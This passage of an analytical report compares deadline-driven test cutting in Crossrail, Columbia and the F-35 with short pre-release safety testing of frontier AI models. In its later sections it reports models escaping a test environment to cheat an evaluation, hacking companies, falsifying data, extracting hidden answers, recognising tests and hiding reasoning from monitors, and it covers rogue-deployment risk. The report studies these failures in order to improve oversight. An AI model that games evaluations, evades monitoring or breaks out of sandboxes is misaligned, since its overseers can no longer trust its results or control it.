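A schedule recorded before the pause and the run's results up to that point would both help settle such questions. Outside evaluators could inspect them without publishing them. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators based inside the company, who could in principle check its account of a pause.

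Outsiders have so far verified only part of what the companies say about safety. METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety groups, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not checked the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

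### Cases that never become public

If the hypothesis is right, some managers will continue a run despite warnings. Companies have the least reason to disclose these cases, whereas announcing a safety pause can improve their reputation. Public examples could therefore make developers look much more willing to stop than they are.

Suppose s is the share of runs with serious warnings that developers stop. They disclose a fraction p of the runs they stop and a fraction q of those they continue. The share of publicly known cases in which the developer stopped is then

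s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

If developers stop 40% of such runs, disclose 90% of the stops and disclose only 10% of the rest, then 86% of the disclosed cases are stops (0.36 ÷ 0.42). An observer would think that developers nearly always stop, though in this example they continue 60% of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, so a handful of known pauses isn't enough to estimate how common pauses are.

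Even the pauses that became public were disclosed late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in a September blog post that it had paused some training itself. That pause was probably still under way in mid-August or had only recently ended. Without the post, an outside researcher might have recorded that Anthropic had seen the warnings and continued training without pausing.

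The four pauses in the table also come from only two companies. Axios reported that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents, so the other labs had warnings to act on too. A fair test would compare how all the labs responded, including any that decided the risk was too small to justify a pause.

Some training runs continue because nobody has noticed a problem. Before the July incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The company has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

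Better tests can also miss problems that appear only in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had not caught, so the company paused access and built new evaluations based on that behavior. A developer that spends too little on monitoring and testing will find fewer reasons to pause, so its record will look better than that of a company that searches harder.

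## How late projects cut testing: railways, spaceflight and weapons

Large projects usually end with testing, because nobody can test a complete system until it is built. When earlier work runs late, managers have to move the finishing date or find the time elsewhere. Pressure to meet a date, called schedule pressure, leads people to shorten, overlap or skip planned work. It tends to fall on testing because the other work is already finished.

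### How testing absorbs a delay

Suppose a project has a 36-month schedule, with 30 months for design and construction and six for testing. Design and construction take 10% longer than planned, so they end in month 33. The table shows the managers' main options.

| Response | When testing happens | Delivery | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the date | Months 34–39 | Month 39 | Full testing, but the project is three months late |
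| Shorten the tests | Months 34–36 | Month 36 | Half the testing time |
| Overlap testing with construction | Months 31–36 | Month 36 | Half the testing happens on an unfinished system |
| Finish testing after delivery | Months 34–39 | Month 36 | People use the system for three months before testing ends |

If managers keep the date and shorten the tests, the share of testing time they lose is

share lost = d × (1 − t) ÷ t

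Here d is the delay to the earlier work as a fraction of its planned length, and t is testing's share of the original schedule. If t is one-sixth, a 10% delay removes half the testing time and a 20% delay removes all of it. Delays of that size are common, for example in the public IT projects that Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied.

Shortening a test period does more harm than it first appears to, because the period also has to include repairs. If the first round of tests takes two months, the original plan leaves four months to fix faults and test again, while the shortened plan leaves one. The managers could truthfully report that they had carried out every planned test, even though they had only a month to act on the results.

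Some American weapons programmes have cut testing after running late. *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, a federal audit from some time after 1973, describes agencies that responded to delays and cost overruns by reducing the scope of critical tests and the hardware available for them, without formally assessing the risks. More recently, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that a hypersonic missile programme had cut its test flights from seven to five and had "effectively zero margin" left.

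Cutting tests saves time but relatively little money. The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, in which engineers check a design as it matures, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic combat conditions. Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* found that operational testing added an average of 0.65% to the cost of 78 programmes. It can still take a large share of a programme's budget in the year it happens, when little money is left for anything else.

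### Crossrail

Crossrail is a railway through new tunnels under central London. In 2010 its public sponsors and Crossrail Ltd, the company building it, agreed to open the central section in December 2018. According to the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, this date drove much of the company's decision-making (*Completing Crossrail*, 2019).

The original schedule already had a lot of overlapping work, with contractors fitting out tunnels and completing stations at the same time. Delays to the stations, track and signalling software then pushed more work towards the end. In October 2017 a failed electrical connection delayed tests of moving trains with the signalling system by three months. By early 2018 there was little time left for the tests the company needed to show the railway was safe.

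Crossrail Ltd alternated periods of testing and construction in the same tunnels so that early tests could reveal faults while engineers still had time to fix them. But the train and signalling software was too immature for the tests to reveal much, and construction workers lost access to the tunnels during testing. This delayed the construction work that full testing depended on.

The company also tried to shorten testing by adding people. Siemens, which was installing the communications equipment, had planned for about 30 technicians to move from station to station. Because the stations were late, many of them needed testing at once. In August 2018 Siemens had only 88 of the 144 technicians it needed, and by October the plan required 160. The forecast cost of the contract rose by 20% in eight months, but the work fell further behind because the technicians were still waiting for equipment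 to test.

Managers had evidence that the date was unrealistic. In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that the main contractors' schedules, simply added together, would end in 2020. He said the official schedule had always been ambitious and was meant "to drive behaviour". But Crossrail Ltd presented it as the real path to completion. The company also cut its risk and planning staff that year because it expected to finish soon.

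In August 2018 Crossrail Ltd announced that it would miss its planned opening date. By March 2019 it had performed 116 tests of the trains and signalling, compared with a target of 270. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021) gives a forecast cost of £18.9 billion, 28% above the funding agreed in 2010. The central section was then due to open in the first half of 2022.

Crossrail is good evidence that late work can reduce the time left for testing, but it does little to show that this makes the finished system dangerous. The company had to prove that the railway was safe before it could carry passengers, so it eventually abandoned its planned opening date. Schedule pressure wasted money and probably added to the delay.

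### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines whether a deadline more than a year away affected NASA's judgement about the foam.

NASA's deadline for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, was 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it further if it missed the date. Managers considered the date realistic when they approved it in 2001. But station parts had to go up in a fixed order, so one late flight could delay all the flights after it. By late summer 2002, NASA would have had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet the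 deadline.

NASA's managers tracked the remaining slack in days, and headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the launch. To recover lost time, they reduced some testing at the Kennedy Space Center, did more tasks in parallel and planned work over the holidays. They also skipped or deferred some tests they had previously classed as requirements. In December 2002 they had no slack left and still expected to be one to two months late.

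None of those reduced tests would obviously have prevented the accident. The schedule more plausibly affected how managers treated a warning. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank during another shuttle's launch and hit a booster rocket. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that area as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which someone had to resolve or show to be safe before the next flight. This time managers only asked for a study of the cause, due after the next launch, and later moved the due date past Columbia's flight.

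The reasoning behind the decision to keep flying was weak. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that the next flight would not lose foam from that area. The board later found such losses on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10%. The safety office had left out several known cases and counted flights without images as though they had lost no foam. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired its mission management team, wrote that the earlier reasoning "was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that managers were worried mainly about delays to later flights, not about Columbia.

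Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, said that every manager had denied there was any schedule pressure, while workers reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board believed the workers. It also had NASA charts from December 2002 that show managers giving up tests and holidays to gain days of slack in the schedule.

The board found only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" the foam decisions. NASA had been launching shuttles despite foam damage since 1981, and in 1992 it launched one without resolving the previous flight's foam anomaly. So managers might have accepted the risk even without the 2004 deadline. But in October 2002 they had a specific reason not to delay the next flight. It would bring home a station crew nearing its 180-day limit in space, and any delay would threaten the Node 2 date.

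Even a full set of tests gives little protection if a deadline makes managers more willing to explain away the results. An AI developer could complete every planned evaluation and then decide, a week before release, that a worrying result was acceptable.

### The F-35

The US military began buying the F-35 fighter aircraft long before it had finished testing the design. Starting production or deployment before development and testing are complete is called concurrency. If testers then find a fault, the manufacturer has to change the design and refit the aircraft it has already built.

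The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly warned about this. In one early report, it estimated from the pace of past test flights that developmental testing would take another 12 months. Programme officials had forecast five months, based on the progress they hoped to make.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) found that the Pentagon planned to leave some critical faults unresolved until after its decision on full-rate production, due in October 2019, although its policy was generally to fix such faults first. GAO blamed a "rush to cross the finish line" (quoted in Navy Times, *Watchdog group to Pentagon*, 2018). Programme officials replied that it was reasonable to fix some faults during production, but they agreed with GAO's recommendation to resolve the critical ones first.

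The full-rate decision then slipped by years because of problems with the simulator that testers needed. Meanwhile the Pentagon kept buying up to 152 aircraft a year, according to GAO findings quoted by Defense One (2022). The "low-rate" stage is supposed to limit how many untested aircraft the military buys, but by then it no longer limited purchases much, as Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete* shows.

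The cost of refitting depends on when testers find a fault:

refit cost = aircraft built per year × years until the fault is found × repair cost per aircraft

At 152 aircraft a year, each month of delay in finding a fault adds about 13 aircraft that need repair. If each repair cost $1 million, finding the fault two years late would add $304 million. The $1 million is an assumption, and a software fix might cost far less or a structural repair more.

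Some overlap between testing and production is unavoidable. Operational testers need aircraft from the production line, because a hand-built prototype may behave differently, and stopping production for years would be expensive. The F-35's problem was that the Pentagon bought so many aircraft while testing kept falling behind schedule.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that Block 4, a programme to modernise the aircraft, was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* adds that the Pentagon accepted some aircraft without combat-ready software and used them only for training. That restriction reduced the danger of incomplete testing, but the Pentagon still couldn't send those aircraft into combat.

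Late repairs are usually cheaper for AI models than for aircraft, because a developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once. But a released model can reach millions of people on its first day, while manufacturers deliver aircraft a few at a time. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published its weights.

### Do tests cause delays, or do faults?

Programme managers sometimes complain that testing makes weapons late. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which is independent of the programmes it oversees, reviewed this claim twice. Gilmore, then head of the office, published the results of the 2011 review, and DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) reports the results of a larger one.

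| | 2011 review | 2014 review |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes examined | 67 | 115 |
| Testing found faults that contributed to the delay | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Problems in running the tests contributed | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Problems in running the tests were the only cause | 1 | 0 |

Most programmes were delayed for several reasons, so the categories overlap. In the 2014 review, 72 programmes also had problems with funding, scheduling or management, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software or combining the parts.

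These counts support DOT&E's view that fixing faults delays programmes far more often than testing does. But problems in running the tests affected almost a quarter of the programmes in the larger review. They were most common in the Navy, where they affected 16 of 43 programmes, often because ships or practice targets weren't available.

Classifying the causes of delay also involves judgement. The only delay that the 2011 review attributed entirely to testing was that of an Army command system whose test unit had been sent overseas. The 2014 review lists a second cause for the same delay. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update, identifies that cause as a problem with manufacturing, software or integration.

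DOT&E had an interest in defending its work, but outside checks broadly support it. A study for the Pentagon's head of acquisition found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or delay. In GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), military officials identified significant disputes with DOT&E in 42 of 454 programmes. GAO examined ten of these disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them. Two of the ten still added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, and military officials thought some of the tests went beyond what was necessary.

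Even when testing isn't to blame for delays, managers have a reason to cut it. If tests find a fault, the manager may have to delay delivery to fix it, but an undiscovered fault causes no delay until the weapon is in use. GAO notes that managers may see reducing or postponing tests as a reasonable way to make up for rising costs and delays. The older federal audit likewise lists fear that bad results could delay or endanger a programme as one cause of inadequate testing.

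Some serious faults are found only in the final, operational tests. In the 2014 counts, operational testing found serious faults in 49 of the 115 programmes, and in 17 of those, developmental testing had found none. One example is Spider, a remotely controlled landmine system. Its developmental tests checked technical requirements but did little to check whether soldiers could operate it. Soldiers couldn't operate it when they tried, and full production began seven years late.

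### Measuring the effect across many projects

Besides counting the causes of delay, DOT&E tested which ones were associated with longer delays. Its *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each cause while holding the others constant. The regression used the logarithm of the delay because a few programmes were extremely late. The table gives the p-value for each cause, which is the chance of seeing at least as strong an association if the cause had no real effect.

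| Cause of delay | p-value |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality problems | 0.001 |
| Funding, scheduling or management problems | 0.08 |
| Critical breach of legal cost limits | 0.08 |
| Faults found in operational testing | 0.11 |
| Faults found in developmental testing | Above 0.30 |
| Problems in running the tests | Above 0.30 |

The strong result is for manufacturing and software. DOT&E says that faults found in operational testing also significantly affected the length of delays, but the p-value of 0.11 misses even the lenient threshold of 0.10 that the office suggests. Problems in running the tests had a p-value above 0.30, which doesn't prove that they had no effect, especially with only 26 cases.

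In 31 of the 39 delayed programmes in the Army section of the 2018 draft, testers found faults that DOT&E counted as causes of delay. The median delay was four years for the 19 programmes in which operational testing found some of those faults, and three years for the 12 in which developmental testing found them all. This fits the idea that faults are harder to fix when testers find them late. But the groups are small, and the most complicated weapons may both take longer to fix and have more faults that only soldiers can find.

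The regression and this comparison are both about how faults lengthen a schedule. To learn whether a tight schedule causes more faults, researchers would need to measure the pressure on each project before its outcome was known and then count faults or accidents. They would also have to separate the effects of pressure from those of difficulty, since a difficult project is likely to have both more faults and less time left.

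One solution would be to study delays with an outside cause, much as Guenzel used stock market movements to study mergers. For example, a flood at a supplier's factory might shorten one project's test period by two months without affecting a similar project. If the first project later had more faults in use, its difficulty would be unlikely to explain them.

DOT&E's reviews can't fill this gap because of how the office chose its programmes. The 2014 review included only programmes that were at least six months late, so it would have left out any that stayed on time by cutting tests, even if their weapons later failed. The reviews therefore omit many of the cases that matter most for safety.

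Some weapons programs had schedules that backfired. The Army's Precision Guidance Kit, which steers artillery shells by GPS, had an 18-month development plan that the responsible official acknowledged was aggressive. The kit was 63% reliable in tests in 2009 and 2010, below the planned 87%, and full production began more than five years late. A slower plan might have produced a better design sooner, though the technology may have been harder than expected.

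Starting a weapon's final tests too early can also waste them. *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014) reports Gilmore's complaint that officials sometimes approved programmes for operational testing before they were ready. In 2011, according to DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, Congress had raised a related concern that operational testers were finding faults that developmental testers should have caught and engineers should have corrected. Crossrail made much the same mistake when it ran trains with unfinished software.

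The consequences can be worse than delay. In 2002, operational tests showed that the Army's latest Patriot air-defence system did not meet all its main performance requirements. The Army put off the decision on full-rate production but kept buying missiles. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The account by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) doesn't establish that the tests had revealed the cause of those deaths, so the case is clearer evidence of the danger of using an unfinished weapon than of the effect of a deadline.

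### Selection and hindsight

Investigators usually examine projects that went wrong, so they may find schedule pressure in disasters simply because most projects have it. Suppose investigators find severe pressure in two-thirds of accidents. If two-thirds of all projects are under severe pressure, the finding is no evidence that pressure causes accidents. If only one-third are, projects under severe pressure have accidents at four times the rate of the others:

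(2/3 ÷ 1/3) ÷ (1/3 ÷ 2/3) = 4

An accident inquiry can't supply the missing figure because it doesn't examine the projects that ended safely. Investigators also know in hindsight which warning mattered, while managers at the time had to pick it out from many others. Employees may remember more pressure after an accident than they felt before it.

This objection is serious for Columbia, where the board had to infer what managers were thinking. It applies less to the claim that late projects cut or overlap their tests. GAO reported the overlap between the F-35's testing and production while it was happening, and the older federal audit described reduced testing across several programmes without starting from an accident. NASA and Crossrail Ltd also recorded their schedule changes before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. There is therefore good evidence for the claim, but much weaker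 evidence of how often cutting or overlapping tests leads to harm.

Deadlines can also help. The National Audit Office calls it "useful and understandable" to press contractors to meet them, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. A project without a deadline can drift, and delays cost money. When Crossrail's opening slipped, its costs rose sharply because contractors had to keep their staff on the project for longer.

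Both projects got into trouble by keeping a date after the plan behind it had stopped being realistic. Crossrail Ltd used an ambitious schedule to motivate contractors but had no separate, realistic one for predicting when the railway would be ready. NASA's date was achievable in 2001, but managers kept it as the slack in their schedule disappeared. The board recommended that NASA regularly review its deadlines to make sure any added risk was understood and acceptable.

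Managers can also meet a deadline and protect testing by delivering less. The Pentagon, for example, now plans to reduce the scope of the F-35's Block 4 upgrade. Cutting features reduces the testing needed if managers do it before the test period begins. An AI developer could launch on time with a risky ability switched off, such as the ability to act on outside computer systems, and add it once the tests were complete. This works only if the developer can reliably disable the ability, which would itself need testing.

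## How long frontier models are tested before use

AI developers, like the builders of railways and weapons, do much of their testing near the end, when a fixed launch date can leave too little time for it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. Employees told the paper that leaders had set a May launch date and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

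In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testing took six months and that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. These accounts relied heavily on anonymous sources at or near one company, but OpenAI's replies defended the quality of its tests more than their length.

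### Outside testers' access since 2025

Test dates are now easier to find because companies and outside testers publish some of them. The table combines dates from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with dates for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested the model.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time |
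|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 22 days from first access to preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

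These figures can't establish a trend, because the testers measured different things. SecureBio studies biological risks, for example, while Apollo looks for deception and sabotage. But all the testing periods are far shorter than the six months reported for GPT-4.

Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and for two of them it could run many tests at once and read the model's written reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra wrote this so often and the time for testing was so short.

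The UK AI Security Institute also ran short of time, which it said reduced the depth of its analysis. It found that Astra had become much better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at solving problems without written reasoning, both of which could help it evade monitoring. The institute could not complete the tests that would have shown how Astra might use these skills while working as an agent.

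OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and the launch came 27 days after its preliminary finding of "Critical" cyber capability. Testing as a whole therefore lasted longer than Apollo's three days. Outside testers can still get only a short period at the end of a long programme, especially if the company wants them to test a near-final version.

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model "under time pressure" to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its test results. Apollo also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, because the model often recognised tests and designing better experiments would have taken too long.

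Outside testing varies from one model to the next. Anthropic included cyber tests by the UK institute in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. The public list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but not Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4. Several other groups examined Astra and Fable 5, so a model missing from METR's list may still have had outside testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the company some discretion, committing it to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

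Even the phrase "before release" can be ambiguous, because it depends on whether a public preview counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release, but two weeks after the launch Google had still not published the model's safety report. Google told Time magazine that it gave the UK institute access only after the launch. In *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Google reports giving an outside tester three to five weeks of "pre-deployment" access. The version it names, Preview 05-06, appears to date from six weeks after the public could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

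### Internal use before release

Staff start using a model before its release, so release is not the only deadline that matters. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR *Updates*, January 2025) that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

Tests timed to finish before release may come too late, because a company's staff may already be using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute reports, based on the companies' own survey answers, that outside testers finished work on GPT-5 after OpenAI's staff had begun using it widely, while outside tests at xAI and Z.ai ended before broad internal use. Suppose staff start using a model six weeks before release and outside testers examine it for the last two weeks. Staff will have used the model for four weeks before any outsider examines it. Adding a week to the end of the test period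 would delay the launch without shortening those four weeks.

The 2026 incidents also showed that testing can itself be the first dangerous use of a model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off. In separate tests, Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

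Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with hacking will score badly on a hacking test even if it knows how. But without those safeguards, the security of the test environment matters more, and developers have to establish it before the evaluation begins. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models used inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He suggested that missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not name one.

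OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them. Use is then restricted for a period before the models become widely available inside the company as coding agents. Anthropic's 24-hour review, described earlier, has a similar purpose. These checks create a new internal deadline, since researchers who expect a model to speed up their work may press for early access to it even when the public launch is months away.

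### How much testing fits into a day

Several developments support OpenAI's claim that a short test period can achieve more than it used to. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own employees to see how Astra might behave as a programming agent, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At ten minutes per answer, a person would need about 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to review Astra's answers alone.

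Automated attacks on Astra's safeguards were another large part of the testing. One portion used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. That would take 23 years on one chip but only 20 hours on 10,000, so a test's length in days is a poor measure of how much computation it used.

Computers save less time on designing experiments and interpreting surprising results, which testers have to do repeatedly. Suppose each round requires two days of design, three days of running tests and two days of analysis. Three rounds fit into three weeks. If automation cuts the running time to three hours, five rounds fit. But a tester with only three days still can't finish one round, because design and analysis alone take four. A tester with a ready-made set of experiments can begin immediately, but may have no time to follow up an unexpected result.

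Some evaluations also take longer as models improve. In one hacking test, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser. Experts then realised that the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the standard version, which took another 12 hours. Testers can run many such attempts in parallel, but they could not have spotted the missing protections before the first result came in.

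Safety reports have also grown longer. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A long report helps outsiders check a company's reasoning, though it may contain many quick tests. Companies also revise reports after publication. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the explanation in Astra's report of what the alignment tests could not establish, and later that month it corrected health scores affected by a configuration error. Such changes might be a sign of haste, but companies that never correct their reports could be doing worse.

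#### Testers inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies on projects that aren't tied to a model's launch. METR's *Updates* describes a staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's monitoring.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it very hard to stop.

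This exercise avoided the usual deadline problem because METR designed it to repeat periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR let them remove confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. Its access depended on the companies' goodwill, which a longer schedule alone wouldn't change.

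### Why more days may not mean better evidence

The version of the model that testers receive matters as much as how long they have it. In the 2025 comparison, OpenAI's longest period of continuous access for outside testers was two to three weeks, shorter than Google's three to five. But OpenAI gave at least one tester a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while Google offered only its ordinary model with the external safety filters switched off. OpenAI's shorter access may therefore have been more useful for measuring dangerous knowledge.

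xAI reported the longest access of all, more than five weeks, and also supplied a version without refusal training. The company still received a failing overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grade covers much more than testing and came months later, so it doesn't show that the tests were poor. It does show that generous access for testers can coexist with weak safety practices overall.

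Refusals can distort a test however long it lasts. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused 35–90% of the questions in two biology tests. It adjusted the scores, but the questions a model answers may be easier or harder than those it refuses. Testers who use the public version of a model face similar problems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when independent groups tried to test Claude Fable 5 after its release, its safeguards blocked some prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. Testing after release therefore can't fully replace testing with special access beforehand.

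#### Cheating and awareness of tests

METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evaluation still produced an unreliable result. METR had the final version of the model, a second version with fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

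METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More time might have allowed METR to build tasks that were harder to cheat on, but repeating the same tasks would not have solved the problem.

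A model that recognises tests creates an even harder problem. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If a is the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, then

rate of misbehaviour in real use = observed rate ÷ (1 − a)

At one high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples. If it recognised the same share of the data-falsification tests and never falsified data in those, the observed rate of 0.17% would imply a real rate of about 0.29%. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down. If Astra had recognised 99% of the tests, the implied rate would be 17%. Running a million more tests would make the observed rate more precise but wouldn't show what share of them Astra recognised. However, Astra may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, in which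 case the observed rate needs no correction.

METR argues that tests before release can't settle whether training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour. Settling that requires deep access to a company's internal systems, including records of how the model behaved during training and everyday use.

The terms of access also affect what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

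### Rivalry and investors as causes of haste

Short test periods would support the megaproject hypothesis only if they resulted from a large project's cost or delays. Published accounts attribute OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o to a fixed launch date and competition, not to a late or over-budget training run. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It was already rushing its tests then, when final training runs cost far less than they do now.

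Rivalry can also weaken a company's rules about when to stop. According to Axios, reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blamed a race to build more powerful systems. But he campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and the companies might also have rewritten the commitments because they found them unworkable. Even with weaker commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses soon afterwards.

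Investors are a third possible source of pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and needed steadily better models to justify those prices. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. Investor pressure is hard to separate from the megaproject hypothesis, because companies raise much of their money to pay for computing clusters. But a software company with no cluster could also rush out a product before selling shares.

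The causes can also combine to shorten testing when no single one would. Suppose training finishes two weeks late and the schedule has one week of slack. A developer that can delay the launch by a week loses no testing time. But if a rival's announcement makes the developer keep its launch date, it must make up the other week, probably by cutting testing.

#### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

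| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Late training or a late cluster | Testing shrinks when earlier work overruns, even without a rival launch |
| Rivalry | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to launch, even if training finished on time |
| Investors | Testing shrinks before share sales or funding rounds and recovers afterwards |
| More efficient testing | Test periods shorten, but testers complete as many useful experiments and miss no more faults |

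Researchers could compare these explanations across many model releases with an equation such as

days cut = a × D + b × R + c × F + e × (D × R)

D is the number of days by which earlier work ran late. R is 1 if a rival was expected to launch within, say, two weeks, and 0 otherwise. F is defined the same way for a share sale or funding round. The coefficients a, b and c measure the separate effects of D, R and F, and e measures how much more a delay cuts testing when a rival is close to launching. A large a would support the megaproject hypothesis, while a large e with a small a would mean that delays mainly cut testing when competition prevents companies from moving the launch date.

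The data would have to include both the test period the company planned before training began and the actual one. Otherwise a company could avoid a recorded cut in testing time by planning too little from the start. Researchers would also need to know which version each tester received, which tests they abandoned and how many faults appeared after release. Even then, with a few dozen releases from a handful of companies, researchers could detect only large effects.

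As with weapons programmes, delays with outside causes, such as a supplier's fault at one company's cluster, would be especially informative. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 may also provide a test of investor pressure. If the approaching sale had been causing haste, outside testers should get more time with later models, unless quarterly results create new deadlines. But Anthropic also changed its safety plans that month by deciding to delay its next pretraining run, which makes the effect of the sale harder to isolate.

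## Contingency reserves and what is left for safety work

A contingency reserve is money, time or computing capacity that planners hold back for needs they can't itemise in advance. As long as some of it is left, an overrun in one part of a project doesn't have to take resources from the others. An AI developer with a big enough reserve could let a training run go well over budget and still carry out every planned evaluation.

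### How planners set a reserve

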